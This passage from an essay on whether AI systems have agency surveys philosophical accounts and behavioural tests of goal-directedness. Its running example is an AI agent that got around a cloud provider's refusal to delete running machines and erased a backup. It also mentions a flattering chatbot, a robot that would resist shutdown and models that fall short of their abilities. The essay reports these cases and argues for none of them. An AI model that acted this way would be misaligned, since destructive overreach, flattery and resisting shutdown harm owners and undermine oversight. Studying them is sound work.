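People specify the goals of most current AI agents, but Chai and Railton do not think agency requires that someone else set the agent's goals, since people revise their own final ends. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for goal complexity, agents at levels 3 and 4 can break a goal into subgoals, but only agents at level 5 can generate their own goal structures without limit.

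By this standard, the manager's agent set only subgoals. One way to check is to imagine that she had written at midnight to say that she no longer needed to cut the bill, because the provider had agreed to a 20 per cent discount. If the agent had then left the idle machines alone, removing them would have been only a means of cutting the bill. If it had kept deleting them, it would have seemed to be pursuing a goal she had not given it.

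Even a subgoal can add something to the request, as when an editor asks for a story about housing and the reporter decides which family to write about. An agent may also have to settle part of the goal it was given. The manager could have meant next month's bill or every bill from then on, and the agent had to act on one reading. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put interpreting underspecified objectives at level 5, together with generating new goals, but even an agent that never generates a new goal has to interpret a vague request. In Anthropic's coding sessions, Claude made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions, a category that includes what counts as done. Agents in ordinary use therefore already settle part of what their goals are, whether or not their subgoals are intentions.

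Choosing a worthwhile goal from scratch is harder. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. According to Fortune, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Trained dispositions are the hardest case. A chatbot that flatters everyone behaves as though it had a goal of pleasing people, even when a user asks for harsh criticism. The user did not set that goal, and the developer may not have chosen it. The goal is the system's own in the sense that it persists across requests and users, but the system did not choose it either. People also acquire many of their goals without choosing them, but a person who notices that she flatters everyone can ask herself whether she wants to continue.

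## Is an AI agent's agency more than material?

Philosophers on all sides can accept that an AI agent has material agency, but they disagree about what it would need for its agency to differ in kind from a compiler's. A chatbot can write a paragraph about whether it flatters people too much, but they also disagree about whether it can actually consider the question.

Part of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, describes a tension between computational and philosophical uses of the word. AI researchers often use it without assuming that a system has experiences or can bear much moral responsibility. But people who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether AI systems meet it.

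### Agency without understanding

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) argues that AI systems have agency but no intelligence, although people usually find the two together. He discusses language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. People often cannot tell these models' text from a person's, yet in his view the models have no understanding or cognitive ability.

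This conclusion depends on the premise that doing a task well does not require understanding it. A pocket calculator, for example, can do long division without understanding what numbers are. Floridi also points out that the models invented facts, broke down unexpectedly and sometimes could not make elementary inferences or do simple sums.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that newer systems match or surpass people on many tests of reasoning and common sense, so the failures are now weak evidence. If mistakes in arithmetic showed that the old models understood nothing, correct answers should be some evidence that the new ones understand something. Floridi can reply that success never proves understanding, but then he needs to explain what would. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* rejects his claim that these systems have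 no intelligence and questions his claim that they are agents. It proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to".

Floridi can attribute agency so readily partly because his definition of it does not require a mind. In 2004 he and J. W. Sanders defined an agent as something that interacts with its environment, acts without constant direction and changes its behaviour through experience.

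Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a stricter definition of agency that, like Davidson's theory, requires beliefs and desires. AI agents "are not known to have mental states" of this kind, so Mitchell and colleagues question whether they have agency at all. They prefer to talk about autonomy, which they divide into five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to a system that writes and runs new code of its own. They conclude that agency gives no philosophical benefit to weigh against the greater risks of the higher levels.

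The phrase "not known to have" leaves open the possibility that AI agents have beliefs. If nobody knows whether they do, nobody knows whether they meet the stricter definition of agency. That definition is also only one of several. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a spider acts by guiding its own movements, whether or not it has intentions, so a lack of mental states would not rule out every form of agency.

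### Do agents have to sustain themselves?

Barandiaran and Almendros think language models are not agents because they do not fully meet any of the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009. A language model fails the individuality condition because it does not produce itself, and its activity does not directly affect it. A bacterium dies if it stops feeding, whereas a model is unchanged after a million conversations unless its developers retrain it. It fails the normativity condition because it does not generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the interactional asymmetry condition because it does not initiate and sustain its interactions with the world. A chatbot, for instance, does nothing until somebody writes to it.

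They conclude that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. They do not mean this as a dismissal, and they think people who describe these systems as mere statistics overlook what the systems can do, including the harm they can cause.

The argument depends on the premise that a goal belongs to a system only if the system itself generates it. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects to accounts that decide whether something is an agent by what it is made of or where it came from. Such an account could deny agency to a machine that behaved and functioned exactly as a person does, which seems implausible. But Barandiaran and Almendros do not have to require living cells. The 2009 account treated life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, so a machine that repaired itself and found its own power might qualify.

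Their conclusions about language models also apply less well to AI agents. Because the agent that cut the cloud bill worked in a loop, its activity affected the agent itself, at least during the task. Once it had started, it was also the continuing source of its interactions with the firm's computers. But nothing it did kept it in existence, and it would have been no worse off if it had failed to cut the bill.

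Suppose the agent had to earn the rent for the machine it ran on, and stopped for good if it could not pay. It would come closer to meeting the conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros could argue that this change matters because the agent's success would then affect its own survival, though it may seem odd that a change in billing could turn software into an agent when it still chooses its steps in the same way. Their underlying disagreement with Dung is about whether agency depends on what a system can do or on whether it has anything to lose.

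Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also contrast AI with a bacterium. They argue that current systems lack even basic agency because they stay within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". The University of Cape Town essay relied on the same idea, but it does not explain a chatbot's unplanned flattery.

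They compare AI systems with people who grow up under oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. The comparison does not support their claim about basic agency, because a woman who has never questioned the values of an oppressive household still acts when she cooks dinner, even though she may lack full autonomy.

### Can software act for reasons?

Daniel Dennett's work suggests that a system can have goals without any special inner ingredient. People take what he called the "intentional stance" when they predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. A chess player facing a computer does this when she expects it to try to capture her queen. She could in principle predict the move from the program's code, but working it out would take far longer than the game allows.

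Dung adopts this idea for the simplest kind of goal. A system has a goal if attributing the goal helps people to predict, understand or control its behaviour. The attribution helps only if the behaviour really has the pattern, so the goal is not just in the observer's mind. A pocket calculator has no goal in this sense. Saying that it aims to get sums right does not help people predict anything beyond what they could from knowing what its buttons do, and there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining.

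The cloud-bill agent does qualify, because an observer who knew only that it was trying to cut the bill could have expected it to look for a way around the provider's refusal to delete a running machine.

Formosa and colleagues object that such goals are more apparent than real, since designers specified what the system optimises. This is not a strong objection to Dennett, because a bacterium's goals were also set by something else, natural selection. A greater problem is that the stance applies to so many things. If a chess program, a bacterium and a person all have goals in the same sense, having goals does not show that an AI agent is more like a person than like a bacterium.

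Patrick Butlin, another philosopher, has a more demanding proposal. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Some of these systems learn directly which action tends to pay off in which situation. Others, called model-based, represent where each action is likely to lead and how good it would be to get there. In a simplified form, they calculate

*Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)*

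Here *s* is the current situation and *a* is a possible action. *P(s′ | s, a)* is the chance that the action leads to a new situation *s′*, and *V(s′)* is the value of that situation. The sum covers every situation that might result.

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a mail room, which is worth 10 points, and every other outcome is worth nothing. The left corridor leads there with probability 0.9 and the right corridor with probability 0.5. Turning left therefore has an expected value of 9 and turning right 5, so the robot turns left. If somebody moves the mail room and updates the robot's map, the robot can change its route at once. A robot that has only learned that turning left earns points will keep turning left until it has failed often enough to learn otherwise.

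Butlin argues that model-based systems act for reasons, because they represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". The fact that the left corridor leads to the mail room counts in favour of turning left, and the robot turns left because it represents that fact.

Dung thinks this shows only a more advanced form of goal-directedness. When a person reaches for a cup, for instance, parts of her brain also calculate the results of possible movements, but she cannot consider these calculations or be aware of them, so they are not her reasons. According to Dung, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs it can combine flexibly and can also consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without meeting these conditions. If it could not, small children might not act for reasons, though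 most people think they do.

It is unclear whether current AI agents meet even Butlin's standard. In a model-based system, an engineer can look up where the program stores its predictions and values. Nobody writes such parts into a language model, and it is an open question whether training has produced something equivalent. An agent can write out a plan that predicts the result of each step, which resembles the reasoning Butlin describes, but the reasons it writes may not be what produced its actions. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, warn that a model's later explanations have a dubious relationship to its earlier output.

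However, the written steps probably do influence the answer. Chai and Railton cite research in which models performed significantly better when they wrote out their reasoning step by step before answering. This does not show that the system endorses what it has written.

### Agency by degrees

Dung sees these disputes as evidence that agency has several parts. The idea has to do several jobs, such as separating acting from merely behaving and explaining how animals differ from one another, and no single property does all of them. The account scores a system on five dimensions:

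- Goal-directedness: how far the system seeks out or maintains certain states, and whether it compares possible outcomes in doing so.
- Autonomy: whether it can start activity by itself, and how much it relies on what it has learned instead of what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: how far it can affect the world without somebody else's help.
- Planning: how far ahead it can coordinate its actions. The minimum is having learned that a step can be useful for what it makes possible later.
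- Intentionality: whether it acts for reasons in the demanding sense.

Chai and Railton describe agency using seven capacities instead of five dimensions. An agent represents its surroundings, itself and its options. It has goals, estimates the value of its options and selects among them. It plans and monitors its progress, and it learns when results differ from what it expected. The seventh capacity, autonomy, is the ability to do all this more or less without outside control.

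They describe these capacities as a connected whole, because together the capacities let a system pursue a goal as circumstances change. Their robot vacuum cleaner, for example, starts up from time to time to check for dust, and turns itself on or off as the dust level changes. The larva of a sponge has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A speck of dust in a draught might follow the same path as the vacuum cleaner, but the vacuum cleaner's path is best explained by how it uses information to complete a task.

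On this kind of account, there is often no answer to which of two systems has more agency. According to Dung, *A* has more agency than *B* only if *A* scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, score low on efficacy but high on every other dimension. An AI agent that controls a data centre might have more efficacy than they do, but it would not have more agency overall, because they would score higher on other dimensions.

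A critic could object that the scores depend on which dimensions a philosopher chooses. Crook uses eight in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, including embodiment. His example is a video recommendation program that has learned to maximise viewing time. He rates it high for goal-directedness, low to moderate for autonomy, and very low for embodiment and for reflecting on its goals. Dung's list doesn't include embodiment, so the same program would look more like an agent under his scheme.

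Crook thinks this unusual combination has practical consequences, because people recognise agents largely by their bodies and self-propelled movement, and the program has neither. A man who wants to sleep may therefore watch until two in the morning without noticing that the program is working against his plans.

The choice of dimensions matters less for that kind of argument than for deciding what agency is. Dung defends the five dimensions as useful and does not claim that they must match some independent fact. Barandiaran and Almendros could therefore accept every score and reply that the scale measures a system's abilities rather than agency.

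### Four systems compared

Dung gives some scores for calculators, chatbots and people. The table below extends the account to a compiler and an AI agent like the one that cut the cloud bill.

| Dimension | Compiler | Chatbot | AI agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None | Minimal | Moderate | High |
| Autonomy | None | None | Low | High |
| Efficacy | None | None | Moderate | High |
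| Planning | None | Minimal | Moderate | High |
| Intentionality | None | Doubtful | Doubtful | High |

The compiler's score for goal-directedness follows from the calculator's. If a programmer leaves out a bracket, the compiler reports an error and stops instead of looking for another way to produce a working program. Dung holds that the other dimensions presuppose at least a minimal goal, because without one there is nothing for the system to be effective at. On this view, the compiler gets no score for efficacy, even though it writes files to a disk.

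Dung attributes to language models the minimal goal of predicting text accurately. A chatbot without tools has no autonomy or efficacy, because it waits for a message and its text affects the world only if a person acts on it. Training with rewards can teach it that one step is useful for a later one, but it cannot make long-term plans if it carries nothing over between conversations.

The AI agent is harder to score. It waited for the manager's request like a chatbot, but then chose its own steps all night. Its efficacy is moderate because Dung reserves the highest scores for systems that act directly on the physical world, although the erased disk was a real loss. The agent could have explained its choice by writing that the machine had been idle for weeks. Its intentionality is still in doubt because nobody has shown that it could treat this as its own reason and decide whether the reason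 was good enough.

The table shows where the distinction between human and material agency stops being useful. It works for the compiler and the person. It also puts the chatbot and the AI agent in the same category as the compiler, since all three are nonhuman and operate without human intervention at each step. That classification is correct, but it leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes the three. An explanation of why the agent got past the provider's refusal has to include the fact that it was pursuing a goal, which the term "material agency" does not convey.

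Classifying the AI agent's agency as human would not help, because human agency is by definition the agency of people, and it is doubtful that the agent acts intentionally. The distinction combines two contrasts, one between people and things and one between acting with and without intentions. These always coincide for engineers, who are people with intentions, and their solvers, which are things without them. If an AI agent ever had intentions, it would be a thing that acts intentionally, which fits neither category.

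The table also shows that material agency differs from human agency in kind, not just in degree. Leonardi's example, the compiler, has material agency but scores zero on every dimension. An AI agent has more than material agency in one respect, because it pursues goals and plans. Whether it also has intentions is unresolved.

### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle would reject the whole table, because they deny that agency is a property of an individual system. In their view, the word "agency" has no meaning apart from how people hold one another accountable.

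Timaite and Castelle use a scheme by the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability includes being open to praise or blame, being entitled to do certain things and having obligations. They applied the scheme to six definitions of agents that AI researchers published between 1993 and 1997. All six covered control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. Castelfranchi expected an agent that had benefited from another's action to return the favour.

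Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users of AI agents similar questions today, such as whether they would accept a gift from one and feel they owed it something in return. Most people would probably find the question absurd, and Timaite and Castelle take such reactions to show that AI agents do not yet have agency in the social sense. They also criticise Mitchell and colleagues for treating full autonomy as something a system could attain by itself, even though their own levels describe how much control people keep.

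Their account explains why observers can disagree about the same system. They cite an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. But the account also makes it hard to say that any of them were mistaken. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this approach because they think a social convention cannot determine what a system is. Dung adds that people's judgements about machines depend heavily on superficial features such as appearance. If painting eyes on a vacuum cleaner made its owners treat it as an agent, they would have learned nothing new about what it can do.

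Someone stranded alone on an island still acts when she builds a shelter, although nobody is there to praise or blame her. Timaite and Castelle could answer that others would hold her accountable if they were there. But that answer depends on something about her that would justify holding her accountable, such as her ability to explain why she built the shelter where she did.

The same problem arises with the proposal that society should license AI agents, as California has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars. A regulator needs a reason to withdraw a licence, and would most obviously look for one in how the cars behave. People do grant the licence, but whether they grant it well or badly depends on what the machine can do.

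### Could agency give a system moral standing?

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, so kicking it is wrong even if it has no owner to upset. If an AI agent were one too, shutting it down in the middle of a task might wrong it.

According to Dung, most philosophers base moral standing on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences such as joy and pain. Several have recently taken seriously the idea that some form of agency would be enough for moral standing, even without consciousness. Dung does not endorse this view but uses the five dimensions to work out which form of agency would be required.

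A system must be goal-directed to have interests based on agency, because otherwise it seeks and avoids nothing. But goal-directedness is not sufficient, since few people would pity a vacuum cleaner that fails to reach its goal because it is stuck under a sofa. Planning would give a system interests in its own future, and one reason death is bad for people is that it defeats their long-term goals. But a plan does not matter more morally just because it reaches further ahead.

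The best candidate is the ability to reflect on one's goals and endorse them. Someone who considers what she wants and decides it is worth having comes to care about it. If a machine could do the same, the argument goes, its interests might matter to it and therefore to others. This is a much higher standard than working unattended overnight. The manager set the cloud-bill agent's target, and nothing suggests the agent evaluated whether a smaller bill was worth having. Printing a sentence that endorses the target would not meet the standard.

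According to the objection from sentience, a frustrated goal is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and if the system feels nothing, nobody is there to be harmed. The philosophical Vulcan, named after a species in *Star Trek*, complicates this objection. It is an imaginary being that is conscious but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. It can still be aware that someone has ruined its plans, and many people would hesitate to say that those plans do not count. Formosa and colleagues use the example to suggest that moral patients need consciousness but not necessarily pleasure or pain. Because the Vulcan is conscious, the example does not support the view that consciousness is unnecessary too.

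This matters for moral agents, beings that can be held morally responsible for what they do. Animals are the usual counterexample to an older view, often attributed to Kant, that moral agents and moral patients are the same beings. A bear that steals food from campers does not deserve blame, but torturing it would be wrong, so the bear is a moral patient without being a moral agent.

Formosa and colleagues ask whether AI could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. They adapt the philosopher James Moor's levels of ethical machines, using toasters as an example. One toaster burns people's hands. Another has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns. Neither deliberates. A third, imaginary toaster turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. Even this toaster would not be a moral agent, since it can do so little. But a system that could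 weigh conflicting moral principles in a wide range of new situations might be one in a limited sense, even if it were not conscious. Developers might build such a system by combining explicit principles with learning from examples.

If consciousness is necessary for being a moral patient, people would owe such a system nothing for its own sake. On this view, they could damage it or switch it off without wronging it, just as they can scrap a car without wronging the car. The system would still be affected, even if it were not aware of any loss. That counts against Floridi and Sanders's reason for dismissing a moral agent that is not a patient as "utterly unrealistic", which was that nothing could affect it.

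The argument works only if consciousness is necessary for being a moral patient but not for being a moral agent. Kenneth Himma, who defends the standard view of moral agency, holds that moral deliberation requires consciousness, so an unconscious machine would be neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. Someone who thinks consciousness is unnecessary for both could conclude that a sufficiently reflective machine would be both. Formosa and colleagues explore the possibility of unconscious moral agents without insisting on it. They also concede that their claim that moral patients must be conscious needs more defence, partly because some people think ecosystems have moral standing without being conscious.

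They are describing possible future systems, since they do not think that current AI has even basic agency. Chai and Railton are more willing to call current systems agents, but see little reason at present to think that these systems have experiences. They add that very little is understood about what produces experience. Other philosophers favour caution towards machines that behave in ways that would normally indicate moral standing. Formosa and colleagues answer that a machine would not become a moral patient just because there was a good reason to treat it as one.

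Companies offer a partial precedent. Chai and Railton point out that a corporation can pursue goals, outlive its members and answer for its misconduct without having a unified mind. Few people think dissolving a company wrongs the company itself, though it may harm its staff, owners and customers. But conscious people do a company's thinking, so the precedent does not show that an unconscious system could deliberate about right and wrong.

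## Can a test tell an agent from a mere device?

It is hard to check from outside whether a system treats a reason as its own, but its behaviour is easier to check. Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists have proposed behavioural tests of agency, most of which develop Dennett's idea of the intentional stance.

### Two explanations of one path

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) distinguish two ways of describing a system. A device description states how the system responds to each input, while an agent description states the system's goal, from which its actions can be worked out. Any system can be described either way, so they ask which description predicts its behaviour better.

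Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and its charging station lies to the north. The robot goes north ten times in a row. If it seeks the station but sometimes makes mistakes, each of those steps might have a probability of 0.9. If it moves at random, each has a probability of 0.25. Each step is therefore 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 times as likely under the goal-seeking explanation, and the ten steps together are 3.6 to the tenth power, or about 366,000, times as likely.

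However, random movement is a weak alternative explanation. A fixed tendency to go north nine times in ten, wherever the station is, explains the ten steps exactly as well as goal-seeking. An observer can distinguish the two by moving the station to the east. Suppose the robot then goes east five times. The goal-seeking explanation gives each of these steps a probability of 0.9. The fixed-tendency explanation gives each about 0.033, since the other three directions share the remaining 0.1 equally. Each step therefore favours the agent by 27 to 1, and all five together favour it by 27 to the fifth power, or about 14 million to 1.

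### What the observer believed beforehand

These odds do not yet give the probability that the robot is an agent, which also depends on the observer's prior, meaning what she believed before she watched it. Bayes' rule combines the two:

*odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)*

Orseau and his co-authors start from even odds, which gives

*P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)*

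Here *A* is the total probability that the agent descriptions give to the behaviour, and *D* is the total for the device descriptions. Observers with different priors can reach different conclusions. An observer who initially thought that only one robot in a million seeks the station, and that the rest move at random, should put the chance that this one seeks it at only about 27 per cent after the ten steps north.

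A device with the robot's whole fifteen-step route written into it predicts every step perfectly, so priors also have to penalize devices that fit too well. One standard remedy, from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, is to give a description *ℓ* bits long a weight of 2 to the power −*ℓ*. Listing fifteen moves takes 30 bits, so the written-out route gets a weight of about one in a billion. "Ten north, then five east" is shorter, so it gets a higher weight. But if the station keeps moving and the robot keeps following it, the list of moves grows, while "go to the station" stays the same length.

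Description length also explains why some cases are borderline. A thermostat's description as a device ("if the room is colder than the setting, start heating") is about as short as its description as an agent ("keep the room close to the setting"). AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes moves, can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so by this test a purely reactive system can be a clear case of an agent.

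Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description based the next move on the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. Each agent description had one of the balloons as its goal. The results correspond roughly to these odds:

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
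| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the distant balloon was stronger evidence of agency than the direct route, because the distant balloon was hard to reach by accident. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Here the triangle counted as an agent only if the agent descriptions allowed its goal to change.

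The choice of priors can also bias the test. Under Solomonoff's weights, a device description can include a program that interprets agent descriptions, so describing any agent as a device adds at most the length of that program to the description. Orseau and colleagues consider weights that also take computing time into account, but then everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising agent descriptions more heavily to compensate. A critic could fairly ask how to set the size of the penalty without relying on the answers people already expect.

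### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. A test based only on what the rock does might classify it as an agent that wants to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise this objection to the earlier method and propose a different definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

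In simplified symbols, let *m* stand for the way the system's actions affect the world, and *π(m)* for the policy it adopts when it has had the chance to learn about *m*. The system is an agent if

*π(m) ≠ π(m′)*

for some change from *m* to *m′*. The difference must also disappear if the system's actions no longer affect anything, because otherwise it may have changed for some unrelated reason.

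Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability *p* and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)*

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, this chance is 0.7, so the mouse should choose right. If the cheese is usually on the left, with *q* = 0.1, the chance falls to 0.3 and the mouse should choose left. The same happens if the ice gets so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. A mouse that learns of these changes and switches sides is an agent by this definition.

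Further experiments can show which results the mouse values for their own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position matters to it only as a means.

A robot that steers towards a beacon on its charging station will follow the station when it is moved east, even if the robot cannot change its steering rule. A stricter test is to rewire the robot so that the command "east" sends it west. To pass, the robot must detect the change and give the opposite command, rather than keep giving the same one and drive away from the station.

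An ordinary thermostat fails for the same reason. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained with rewards, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually does not. They stress that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

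This is harder to apply to the AI agent that cut the cloud bill. Its model had stopped learning before the manager typed her request. But suppose the provider had announced a large fee for deleting machines, and the agent had read the notice and paused them instead. Its commands would have changed because their effects had changed. One could call this adaptation, or say that the model followed the same fixed rule, which already covered what to do after reading such a notice.

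The method also has trouble separating agents that share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot helper with the same goal, it attributed all the decisions to a single agent. This seriously limits its use for separating a person's contribution from a machine's. The method also requires experiments in which the system can learn about each change, which may be impractical outside a simulation.

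### Degrees of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a utility function predicts a system's behaviour. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. For a single decision, one can write their measure as

*G = max over β of the average of [log p(a | s) − log(1/n)]*

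Here *n* is the number of available actions, and *p(a | s)* is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gives to action *a* in situation *s*. This probability is proportional to *exp(β × U)*, where *U* is the action's expected utility. When *β* is zero, the modelled goal-seeker chooses at random, and as *β* rises it chooses the better action more reliably. The measure uses whichever *β* best predicts the system's real behaviour, so a system can be goal-directed without being very good at reaching its goal.

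Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the measure tests whether the result is likely to be an accident, not whether the mouse likes cheese.

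In small experiments, the score fell towards zero as the behaviour became more random. It also fell when the goal became easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. But the score compares a system's behaviour with random behaviour, so the device that always goes north scores highly for the goal of being further north. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

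The score also depends on which outcomes a researcher measures. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. A researcher could also miss a goal by not measuring the right outcome. If she measured only the cloud bill, she would get no evidence about whether the agent was also trying to make its final report look impressive.

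### A causal definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a similar method to define the intention with which a system acts. A system that does *a* intends to cause an outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would be just as good for it once *o* was guaranteed to follow from *a′* too. In simplified symbols, the condition is

*U(a′, with o guaranteed) ≥ U(a)*

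where *U* is the expected utility for the system.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money without it. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

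Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and she would keep the money if she could get only one of these. The full definition therefore lets a set of outcomes count as intended together, provided no smaller set would be enough. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives but does not want.

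The definition includes means as well as ends, as Bratman's account of planning does. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and operate the machine. If staying on is part of its plan, it also intends to resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it that goal.

In the cloud-bill case, the agent would have had no reason to delete the idle machines if they were going to disappear anyway, so in this sense it probably intended to delete them. If the backup were going to disappear anyway, the agent would still have deleted the machines to save money, so it did not intend to destroy the backup. An engineer could check both answers by rerunning the agent in two copies of the firm's system, one where the machines are already set to disappear and one where the backup is.

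This is a weaker idea of intention than the one philosophers usually apply to people, because the agent doesn't have to be able to give its reason or to have committed itself to anything. Ward and colleagues distinguish it from intentions for the future and from intentional mental states. They offer one version based on how the system represents the world and another based only on its behaviour. The two agree if the system acts optimally across a wide range of changes, but real systems often don't.

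### Testing language models

A system can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, which is close to what people call effort when they talk about a student. Their formula is

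*GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)*

*R* is the model's average result, *R₀* is the average result of acting at random, and *R\** is the average result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm in height, and the model could average 16.8 cm but averages 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it fully uses them.

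They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model worked with three, four or five simulated blocks and could measure a block as often as it liked, though each measurement contained random errors. There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the highest possible tower from two blocks.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known heights into two towers that are as equal as possible.
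- Plan and execute: work out such a division and build it, despite distractions and moves that sometimes go wrong.
- Combined task: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate *R\**, the researchers separately tested skills such as measuring and stacking. They then simulated how well each model would do if it used these skills fully in the larger task.

Most models did not use their abilities in full. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest but still appeared to fall somewhat short on information gathering and the combined task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

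The goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan what to build. No model performed perfectly on the plan-and-execute task, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on it. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer did not matter made it do worse.

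A model that scores low may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing one of those goals instead. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the ranking is mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

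A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed an agent's surroundings and gave it tasks with more than one goal. The agent was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. It was robust to changes that didn't affect difficulty and to goals that mattered only as a means to another goal. Its pursuit of a goal in altered surroundings supports describing it as an agent, but a system that only sought its goal would have ignored the irrelevant cues.

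The study also used probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. Probes could help when an agent fails and its behaviour does not show whether it was incapable or pursuing a different goal. But finding this information in a model does not by itself show that the model uses it.

### What a high score leaves open

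Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough for agency. They require actions to be based on beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from a model of the world, and to be explainable by the system's internal states. They illustrate this with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, which can go left or right or first look for a cue. They measure its "empowerment", or how much its choice of action can affect what it expects to observe:

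*E = max over p(a) of I(A; O)*

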